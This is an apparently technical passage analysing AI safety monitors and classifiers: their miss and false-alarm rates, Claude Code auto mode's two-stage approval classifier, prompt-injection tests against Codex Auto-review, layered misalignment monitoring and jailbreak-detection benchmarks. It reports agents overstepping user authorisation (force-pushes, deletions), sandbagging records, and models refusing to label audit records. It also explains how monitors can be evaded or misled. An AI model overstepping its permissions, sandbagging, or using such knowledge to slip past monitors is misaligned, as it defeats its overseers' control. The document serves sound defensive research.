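Even a very accurate monitor can produce more false alarms than catches when honest runs are far more common than bad ones, so these figures don't mean that the auditors were too suspicious. A monitor that catches 98% of bad runs and flags 5% of honest ones has a d′ of 3.7, far above anything in AutoMonitor-Bench's tables, but it would still produce the reported ratio if about 3.3% of runs were bad. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, reviewers would face about 510 false alarms for every real catch.

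Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't yet suitable where people must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of that kind needs no correct verdict on any particular run, only good figures for the two error rates:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

If an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 6.9% of runs, then about 2% of runs are bad. But if the true false alarm rate were 4%, the same share of flags would mean that about 3% are bad. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can cause a large relative error in the estimate of how common it is.

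Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them. An automated system needs a rule for runs that have no verdict. If it lets them through, every refusal on a harmful run becomes a miss.

### How the choice of test attacks changes the miss rate

The UK AI Security Institute reported in November 2026 that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the testers produced the attacks. Two monitors' miss rates are therefore comparable only if both faced the same attacks.

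Other studies suggest the same. In the less-is-more experiments, monitors that read an agent's reasoning caught far more sabotage when the agent believed that nobody would read it. Hall and Thompson note that many of the sandbagging records in METR's collection came from models instructed to sabotage a task, and that those instructions were later edited out of the models' reasoning. A model that hid its ability for its own reasons might leave different traces.

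Yang and colleagues faced a related choice when they built their gaming cases, because in real work it is often unclear whether a bad result comes from cheating or incompetence. They therefore added prompts that tempted models to exploit a flaw, and kept only the cases that two human reviewers agreed on. This made the labels reliable but removed the ambiguous cases, where an innocent explanation is most plausible and a monitor's leaning most affects its verdict.

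*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a monitor's accuracy doesn't establish whether it will prevent harm, because the greatest risks may come from an adversary trying to evade it. Tests of whether reasoning helps a monitor have the same limitation. If the attacks are easy, a monitor may catch nearly all of them with or without reasoning, so the test would show no benefit. If the attacks are designed to look innocent, the same reasoning could help the monitor recognize them or lead it to conclude that they are harmless.

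## What happens when a reasoning stage can clear an alarm?

Some developers save time and computing power by using reasoning only to review alarms. A fast classifier checks every action, and a reasoning model then decides which alarms to uphold. This can remove most false alarms, but the reasoning model can't catch anything the fast classifier misses. The same limit applies to OpenAI's approach of running smaller classifiers first.

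### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who tire of approving requests can turn them off, but then nothing stops a dangerous action. Auto mode gives the decision to a safety classifier instead.

The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check by the classifier. The user can review those edits later. The classifier checks every other action, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It has to decide whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to delete the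 copies on a shared server.

The fast check outputs a single word, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "yes", the classifier reads the same input again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. If the reasoning stage upholds the alarm, auto mode blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user.

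The classifier can write its own reasoning, but it is given only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results the agent's tools return, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions.

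Tests supported this choice. When the classifier could also read the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and exposes the classifier to less of the agent's framing. This resembles the explanation for the less-is-more effect. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

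### Results by stage

Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' real use of Claude Code, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

| Test set | Cases | Error | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms (95%). Of the real problems that the fast check had caught, it cleared 39 of the 982 leaks (4%) and about 11% of the overeager actions.

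The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. It could be an average over repeated runs, though that would take at least seven runs of all 52 cases, or come from a slightly different set of cases. The 17% figure fits nine misses.

With nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate on actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. A classifier might find those harder to catch too.

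### Why the misses had to rise

The error rates of the two stages combine as follows:

recall of both stages = recall of the fast check × share of real alarms upheld

false alarm rate of both stages = false alarm rate of the fast check × share of false alarms upheld

Neither share can exceed 100%, so the second stage cannot raise recall. Even an excellent reviewer would add misses unless it upheld every real alarm. The rise from 6.6% to 17% is therefore not evidence that reasoning made the classifier worse at recognising danger.

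A fairer comparison is with a stricter fast check that also raises false alarms on only 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic doesn't report results for such a check, but the bell-curve model used earlier gives a rough estimate. The fast check has a d′ of about 2.9 on overeager actions and about 3.5 on data leaks. The table shows what happens if its threshold rises until its false alarm rate is 0.4%.

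| Classifier | False alarms | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check as used | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Stricter fast check (estimate) | 0.4% | 41% | 21% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On this estimate, the reasoning stage prevents more than half the misses that a stricter fast check would make. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curves, because it extrapolates from a single measured point far into the tail. Anthropic could test the estimate directly by raising the threshold on the probability of the word "yes".

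The result can be reconciled with Chegini and colleagues' finding that classifiers usually caught less at a 1% false alarm rate when they reasoned, because the two setups reach a low false alarm rate differently. Chegini and colleagues had to raise the threshold on scores that reasoning had pushed close to 0 or 1. Auto mode requires two "yes" verdicts, so it doesn't need finely graded scores after the reasoning.

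The reasoning stage could instead run on every action. It would then miss at most about 17% of the overeager actions, since it might catch some that the fast check allows, but it would use more compute and raise at least as many false alarms.

Whether auto mode defaults to benign also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one checked action in 1,000 is overeager, the reasoning stage does more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. That is possible, because a false alarm usually means one retry, while a miss could let the agent delete a production database. But frequent false alarms would also bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to avoid. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at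 0.4%.

### Approvals that covered less than the classifier thought

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but accepted an approval that didn't cover the action. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. The classifier recognised the force-push but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier took that as approval for the new one.

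These misses resemble those of chatbots that notice a risk and then assume benign intent, except that the classifier's excuse has a real basis, because the user did ask for a clean-up. Telling the classifier to ignore unsupported explanations would therefore not be enough, because it has to determine how far the user's approval extends. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

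This is some of the most direct evidence that a safety classifier can recognise a danger and then reason its way to "benign", but it rests on few cases. If the pipeline missed nine overeager actions and the fast check had already let through three or four of them, the reasoning stage cleared only five or six. Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined. It also doesn't report whether removing the mistaken step changes the verdict, so the step may only justify a verdict the classifier would have reached anyway.

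*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on exactly this weakness. Its 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent could change, how much damage it could do or how much risk was acceptable. The tasks included deleting branches and restarting services. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the results:

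| Actions | Should have been blocked | Missed | Acceptable | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |

The two rows imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier. The paper attributes much of the high miss rate to file edits, which auto mode doesn't check inside the project folder. Neither a better reasoning stage nor a lower threshold would catch those edits.

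Among the actions it did check, the classifier blocked 30% of those it should have blocked and 32% of the acceptable ones. It was no better than chance at telling them apart, so the misses reflect an inability to distinguish them more than a bias towards "benign". The totals combine both stages, so they don't show which one let the 64 actions through. A Claude Opus model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and reasonable people could disagree about many of the labels because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

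Anthropic later limited what the classifier may clear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of "hard denies", including sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge how far a user's approval extends for these actions, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

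### Compared with human reviewers

Auto mode replaces a human decision, so its misses matter less if people would have missed the same actions. Anthropic tested whether people would miss them, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

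The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Those six were only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so asking an equally inattentive person to check everything auto mode allows would add little.

The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles the way people miss more targets when targets are rare, though boredom or tiredness could also explain it. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

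The study gives no false alarm rate for either side, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would also have blocked. The 0.4% from the earlier tests may not apply, because Anthropic had changed auto mode since then. The blog gu-log (2026) had already reported the stage results in March, five months before the human study came out. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and developers who were might refuse more often.

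Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

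Giving the classifier more context seems to have reduced misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Anthropic doesn't report how false alarms changed, so part of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more actions in general.

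OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed environment where Codex works. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 720 prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Of these, 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

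None of the same attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, because only about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded when the models ran without it.

### OpenAI's layers

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the longer chain OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. At the bottom are activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Above them are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find.

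Long chains can make false alarms very rare, but small losses of recall add up. Suppose each of four automated layers passes on 95% of the bad runs that reach it and 10% of the honest ones. Of a million honest runs, only 100 would reach a person, but the chain would also lose about 19% of the bad runs. Improving the investigators at the top could recover some of these, but not the 5% that the probes in the first layer never passed on.

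The people at the end of such a chain can count the false alarms among the cases they receive, but they can't count the bad runs that an early layer cleared, because the statistics record those the same way as honest runs. OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring) and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that someone noticed, and simulated attacks may differ from what agents do in practice. An audit of current traffic can avoid both problems if it includes runs that no monitor flagged.

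### Estimating misses from a random sample

An operator can estimate the number of misses by sending a random share of the unflagged runs for full review, along with the flagged ones. Because the choice is random, the sample represents everything the monitor let through:

estimated misses = bad runs found in the sample / share sampled

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 runs and flags 2,000, and investigators confirm that 60 of those are bad. The operator also sends them a random 5% of the 98,000 unflagged runs, and they find two bad runs among these 4,900. Dividing 2 by 0.05 gives an estimated 40 missed runs, so the monitor missed about 40% of the bad runs. Without the sample, the operator would know only that 3% of the flags were right, and might raise the threshold and miss even more.

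An estimate based on finding two bad runs is very uncertain. The true number of missed runs could plausibly be from about 5 to 144, a miss rate of 7% to 71%. Even if the operator found no bad runs, there could still be about 60 misses, a miss rate of 50%. The operator would need to combine samples over many months, or review a larger share, to get a useful figure.

The audit also needs a very accurate reviewer. If an automated reviewer wrongly judged 0.1% of honest runs dishonest, it would add about five false discoveries to the two real ones, and the estimated miss rate would rise from 40% to 70%. People therefore have to confirm each discovery. Mistakenly clearing a dishonest run is harder to correct, because a run that looks innocent to both the monitor and the reviewer is counted as honest.

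An operator of a system like auto mode can learn more by separately sampling the actions that the reasoning stage cleared after an alarm and those that the fast check allowed at once. If Anthropic's results hold in ordinary use, an action in the first group is about 18 times as likely to be overeager as one in the second. If one in 1,000 checked actions is overeager, the rate would be about one in 780 in the first group and one in 14,000 in the second. Reviewing the first group would therefore uncover misses much faster, and would show how often the reasoning stage cleared a correct alarm. The operator would still need a smaller sample of the second group, because the fast check's misses appear only there.

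## Are more capable models more vigilant?

Replacing a classifier with a stronger model does not always reduce misses. Stronger models are usually better at telling harmful cases from benign ones, but several recent models flag less readily than smaller or older models in the same family, and some of them miss more attacks.

### What "stronger" can mean

A stronger model may be larger or newer, reason more about each case, or have had more training to help users and avoid needless refusals. Each of these differences can raise a classifier's sensitivity (d′) and move its criterion (c) in either direction.

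A larger model has more knowledge, so it can read a request written in Base64 or Zulu, and it may recognise that a harmless-looking list of ingredients makes a poison. The same knowledge helps it generate both innocent explanations for an odd request and ways the request could do damage, which could push its verdict towards either "benign" or "harmful".

More reasoning lets a monitor compare an agent's report with what the agent actually did, but it has shifted the criterion for flagging in different directions. In Llama 3 8B, reasoning reduced false alarms and probably added misses. In AutoMonitor-Bench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had fewer misses but flagged more honest work.

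Training against needless refusals can teach a model to distinguish a question about killing mosquitoes from a threat. But a model can also avoid such refusals by requiring stronger evidence of harm before it refuses. If that higher threshold carries over to classification, the criterion c rises while sensitivity, d′, stays the same. Training against harmful answers could lower c.

A new release often changes all of these at once, so comparing it with the previous model rarely reveals which change affected the misses.

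### General models against specialised filters

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models could detect misuse better than filters built to do so. Its benchmark, BELLS, sorts prompts by severity (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are direct or disguised as jailbreaks. Each level of severity has 330 direct prompts, and the harmful ones include 30 from each of 11 categories, such as fraud, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers turned direct prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks by scrambling the text, putting it into a ready-made story or role-play, or having another model rewrite it.

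The researchers compared six general models with five specialised filters. They gave the general models a plain instruction to output only 1 for a harmful prompt or 0 for a benign one. One of the filters, NVIDIA's NeMo, is also a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The false alarms in the table are on direct benign prompts. The published table appears to swap the headings of its two detection columns, so the columns below follow the paper's breakdown by type of harm.

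| System | Type | Direct harmful prompts missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 13.4% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | General | 16.0% | 11.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 21.4% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 19.3% | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 23.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | General | 13.0% | 35.6% | 10.6% |
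| NeMo (GPT-3.5) | Specialised | 13.8% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 33.5% | 22.2% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 99.8% | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 76.4% | 45.1% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 95.1% | 45.5% | 0.6% |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed nearly every direct request for something harmful, partly because both are designed to detect jailbreaks. They seem to respond more to the form of a prompt than to what it asks for. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is meant for direct requests, and the researchers tested it only on those. It still missed about 37% of them, more than any of the general models did.

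Mariaccia and colleagues rank the systems by a score that gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter to each kind of detection. LLM Guard scored 0.70 out of 1, but a filter that labelled everything benign would score 0.50, so the separate error rates are a better guide to vigilance.

NeMo and GPT-4 allow a rough comparison between two generations of OpenAI models. They missed almost the same share of direct harmful prompts, but GPT-4 raised far fewer false alarms. These rates give a d′ of 1.97 for NeMo and 3.28 for GPT-4, and a c of −0.10 and 0.53. The newer model was much less inclined to flag prompts, but it missed about the same share of harmful ones because it was much better at distinguishing them from benign ones. The different instructions may explain some of the difference, and GPT-4 had also helped to label the test prompts.

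All six general models missed at least 70% of the harmful requests for expert advice, and DeepSeek V3 caught only one in 30. Llama Guard 4 caught almost half. The general models had no policy to follow, only the word "harmful", so their misses may reflect a different definition of harm from the benchmark's.

The researchers also had general models answer the prompts, and compared each answer with the model's own label. The answer and label conflicted for about 30% of prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half with Mistral Large. These conflicts include refusals of prompts the model had labelled benign, so the figures are upper limits on how often a model answered a prompt it had labelled harmful. A chatbot that has become more willing to answer is not necessarily a more lenient classifier, as with the reasoning models Yong and Bach tested.

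Mariaccia and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2025, and both the models and the filters have changed a great deal since. A follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems and found that the best filters had caught up with general models on direct prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 5.1% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, missed 6.5% of harmful prompts. General models still did better on jailbreaks. The filter Lakera Guard caught 95% of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 82% of harmless requests written in the same style.

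### Comparisons within one model family

The follow-up also compares six pairs of general models from the same developer on four sets of jailbreaks. The table shows how the error rates changed from the smaller or older model to the larger or newer one, with d′ and c calculated from them. A rise in c means a shift towards "benign".

| Pair | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 23.4% → 22.3% | 25.6% → 14.4% | 1.38 → 1.82 | −0.04 → 0.15 |
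| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 9.5% → 13.6% | 15.9% → 12.5% | 2.31 → 2.25 | −0.16 → 0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano → mini | 11% → 18.5% | 17.9% → 7.6% | 2.16 → 2.33 | −0.16 → 0.27 |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 25.6% → 31.7% | 29.3% → 9.7% | 1.20 → 1.77 | −0.06 → 0.41 |
| Ministral 14B → Mistral Large 3 | 31.7% → 31.8% | 9.7% → 6.1% | 1.77 → 2.02 | 0.41 → 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b → 120b | 32.7% → 11.8% | 9% → 14.7% | 1.78 → 2.23 | 0.44 → −0.07 |

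Three of the stronger models missed clearly more attacks. Waibl and colleagues conclude that capability lowers false alarms rather than misses. The calculated values indicate that the stronger model was usually better at telling attacks from harmless prompts, and that the extra misses came from a higher threshold for flagging. Under the bell-curve model, Ministral 14B would catch about 89% of the jailbreaks if it flagged as many harmless prompts as the 3B version does. It actually caught 68%, compared with 74% for the 3B version.

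GPT-5.4 is different. Its d′ was no higher than GPT-5.2's, so no gain in ability offset its shift towards "benign". The drop is small enough to need caution, because GPT-5.2 itself caught 4.3 percentage points fewer direct harmful prompts than it had about six months earlier under the same name, and Waibl and colleagues could not identify why.

Two of the pairs are harder to compare. Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of the prompts sent to the Claude models, and the benchmark counts each block as a flag, so those rows partly measure the filters. The smaller gpt-oss model gave no verdict on many prompts, and the table leaves out these refusals. Counting them as flags removes the difference in false alarms and shrinks the larger model's lead in detection from 18.5 points to 11.1.

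A false alarm in this test means flagging a harmless request that is written like a jailbreak. Few ordinary users write such prompts, although someone writing fiction might, so avoiding these false alarms may matter little to an operator. In that case, the reduction in false alarms from three of the models doesn't make up for the additional attacks they missed. The reduction seems more worthwhile for an operator whose users often write elaborate role-play.

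On direct prompts, larger models did not consistently miss more harmful prompts than smaller ones. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 5.1%, compared with 7.3% for its 0.6B version, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano both missed 10.5%. Mistral Large 3 missed 9.6%, while the much smaller Ministral 3B missed 7.1% but raised more false alarms.

The Claude models had the strongest bias towards "benign" among the leading general models. Sonnet 4.6 missed 26% of the openly harmful prompts and Haiku 4.5 missed 35%, and neither flagged any of the harmless ones. But when they classified a chatbot's answers to the harmful prompts, Sonnet missed only 9% of the harmful answers and Haiku 8%. Longer instructions to check whether answering would break a usage policy raised Sonnet's accuracy on prompts by ten percentage points.

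The same longer instructions had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, lowering its accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1%. It raised no false alarms with either version, so its miss rate rose from about 8% to 18%. Waibl and colleagues suspect that longer instructions lead some models to invent edge cases that excuse a harmful prompt, but they did not test this. The result of comparing two models with a single set of instructions can therefore depend heavily on which model the instructions suit.

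On another benchmark, larger and newer models lean more towards the label "harmful". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public datasets. The items include chatbot prompts, toxic statements and descriptions of immoral acts.

| Pair | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 32B | 26.1% → 8.7% | 15.1% → 18.6% | 1.67 → 2.25 | 0.20 → −0.23 |
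| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-5.4 mini | 24.9% → 19.4% | 5.7% → 9.7% | 2.26 → 2.16 | 0.45 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → reasoning version | 7.7% → 20.8% | 84.8% → 16.5% | 0.40 → 1.79 | −1.23 → 0.08 |

The larger Qwen model missed a third as many harmful items as the smaller one. Hu treats the larger model's result as only indicative, because it ran at reduced numerical precision on some of the datasets. GPT-5.4 mini also missed fewer harmful items than GPT-4.1 mini, but its d′ was slightly lower, so the drop came mainly from flagging more items.

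The Llama pair shows why a rise in misses does not by itself establish a default to benign. The original model flagged so many items, including 85% of the harmless ones, that it missed few harmful ones. The second version, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, missed almost three times as many, but its criterion was close to neutral and it was far better at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones.

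Small models have sometimes been more accurate than larger ones, but accuracy alone doesn't show which are more vigilant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the 2B version of ShieldGemma was right 62.4% of the time and the 9B version 54.7%. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 59.9% for the 1B version and 48.4% for the 8B. The larger guards may have had more misses, more false alarms or both. How two models compare can also differ between tasks. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), which tested how well models judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded, gpt-oss-20b did slightly better than gpt-oss-120b.

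### Are weak judges the credulous ones?

In debate experiments, two models argue for different answers and another model judges who is right. Researchers found that a weaker judge rarely took seriously the possibility that a debater was lying, however they worded its instructions, and often accepted the dishonest debater's claims despite clear evidence against them. The problem mostly disappeared with a more capable judge.

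Their explanation is that a good monitor needs a minimum level of ability, including the ability to consider that what it reads may be false. If so, a monitor much weaker than the agent it watches can still be adequate, provided it meets that minimum. The observation is informal and has no error rates, and the researchers had barely tried fine-tuning the weaker judges, which might also have solved the problem.

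The less-is-more experiments on sabotage fit this account, since the more capable monitor's performance dropped less when it read the full record. In Hu's benchmark, the small model OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

But a weak judge can also be far too suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as OLMo, flagged most of the harmless items in the same test. In the restaurant recommendation experiment, confident accounts made three open models more suspicious but barely affected two Claude Opus models. OLMo's lean also came partly from the answer format. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction of its errors on some datasets, as would happen if it favored one letter regardless of the item.

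These results suggest that capability makes a judge less easily swayed by irrelevant features, such as a confident tone or the order of the options. Removing such an influence reduces misses in one model and false alarms in another. More capable models can still be swayed, however, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the perspective of the agents whose very long records it reviewed.

A frontier model may also give no verdict, as when two Claude models refused to label METR's records. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) left Claude Opus 5.5 out of a comparison of agent monitors because the model blocked too many requests.

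### How far the claim holds

The evidence does not show that capable models generally default to "benign". The criterion moved towards "benign" in five of the six pairs on jailbreaks, but it moved the other way for the larger Qwen model and for GPT-5.4 mini on Hu's items. GPT-5.4's criterion moved towards "benign" but only reached a neutral point.

Some capable models do lean towards benign on some tasks. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large 3 do so on jailbreaks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does so on direct requests when its instructions are short. Whether such a lean amounts to a default to benign depends on how rare attacks are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and an operator can't learn either from a benchmark. The case that Sonnet defaults to benign is fairly strong wherever a miss does serious harm, because it missed a quarter of openly harmful requests without raising one false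 alarm in 300.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training models to avoid needless refusals. Such training would explain why newer models raise fewer false alarms on alarming but harmless prompts, and why some of them miss more harmful ones. Testing this would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in that training, and measuring misses and false alarms separately.

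## What lowers the miss rate without flooding reviewers with false alarms?

A developer can reduce a classifier's misses by lowering its threshold, improving its scores or giving it better evidence. Lowering the threshold is easiest, but it also causes more false alarms. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a classifier with a d′ of 2 catches 37% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to catch 64% raises the false alarm rate to 5%, so reviewers have five times as many false alarms to read. If better scores or evidence raised d′ to 3, the classifier would catch 75% of attacks and still flag only 1% of benign cases.

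Correcting a label prior also amounts to moving the threshold, and so do instructions that only make a monitor more likely to flag any input. A fair test of any remedy therefore compares recall at the same false alarm rate.

### Averaging scores and asking for certainty

Reasoning gives some benign cases harm scores near 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart from attacks. Chegini and colleagues tried to separate the two by scoring each case with reasoning on and off and averaging the scores. Suppose a harmless prompt and an attack both score 99.9% with reasoning, but 20% and 80% without it. Their averages are about 60% and 90%, so a threshold of 75% separates them.

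On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 79.2% with averaging, 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. But CovidQA tests for unsupported answers, not harm, and reasoning helped more than usual there.

Averaging did much less for harm detection. Across the nine safety test sets, three of the five chat models caught slightly more harmful text with averaging than with reasoning off, by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Llama 3 1B caught 1.7 points less, and Qwen2.5 32B caught 3.1 points less (33.0% compared with 36.1%). A developer who needs a low false alarm rate on harmful text could therefore do about as well by switching reasoning off, which also takes less compute than running the classifier twice.

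Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only above a set level of certainty, from 60% to 99%. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction made less difference with reasoning off.

With the instruction, QwQ-32B still caught less than the 49.7% of the same set it caught in the main experiment, with reasoning off and no such instruction. K2-Think caught more than its own comparison figure of 49.4%, but reasoning off was still the better choice across the test sets. The instruction is also to flag less, so it would probably add misses at the default threshold. A developer who uses it has to set the threshold again.

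### Arguing for both readings

Islam and colleagues' guard model, ARBITER, changes how the classifier reasons. Before it decides, it has to write the strongest innocent reading of a prompt and the strongest harmful one, so it always has an alternative to the innocent explanation. The deliberative monitors do much the same with agents' records.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write its own training examples without showing it the correct labels. The model first wrote an innocent reading of up to 24 tokens, based on the instructions and the prompt. It then wrote a harmful reading of the same length from the same instructions and prompt, without seeing the innocent one. It then received both readings, in random order so that neither would benefit from its position, and wrote a comparison of up to 40 tokens.

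The researchers added the correct winner and a final answer to each example, then fine-tuned the same model on the expanded examples. The final answer contains the label and, for harmful prompts, the words that make the prompt harmful.

In use, ARBITER always writes the innocent reading first, then writes the harmful one with the first in its context. So the independence and random order apply only to how the researchers made the training examples. Coming first could still give the innocent reading an advantage, which the researchers didn't test.

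The new training loss mentioned earlier, which averages the error in each part of the output separately, gives the parts these weights:

loss = 1.0 × label + 1.0 × explanation + 0.5 × winner + 0.2 × alignment + 0.1 × reasoning + 0.1 × formatting

The alignment term compares the model's internal state during the comparison with its state during each reading, and favours a match with the reading that fits the correct label. The label carries about a third of the total weight, however long the reasoning is. The exact weights matter little, since F1 on a development set stayed between 87.0 and 88.7 when the researchers changed them one at a time.

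ARBITER did well on data unlike its training set. Trained separately on three datasets and tested each time on the other two, it beat the other guards trained on the same data in five of six comparisons. Ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, show where the gains came from. The table averages F1 over all nine combinations of training and test set.

| Reasoning | Ordinary loss | Separate averages |
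|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | Not tested |
| One line of argument | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both readings, then a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new loss. With the ordinary loss, writing both readings did worse than no reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. With the new loss, writing both readings did better than writing a single line of argument in seven of the nine, but by only one point on average. In the least stable case, individual scores varied by about that much between training runs.

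A guard may also consider a harmful reading and still reject it when it is right. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 36% of the harmful prompts in the WildGuard test, while the version trained on WildGuardMix missed 14%. Both flagged 6 to 7% of the harmless prompts.

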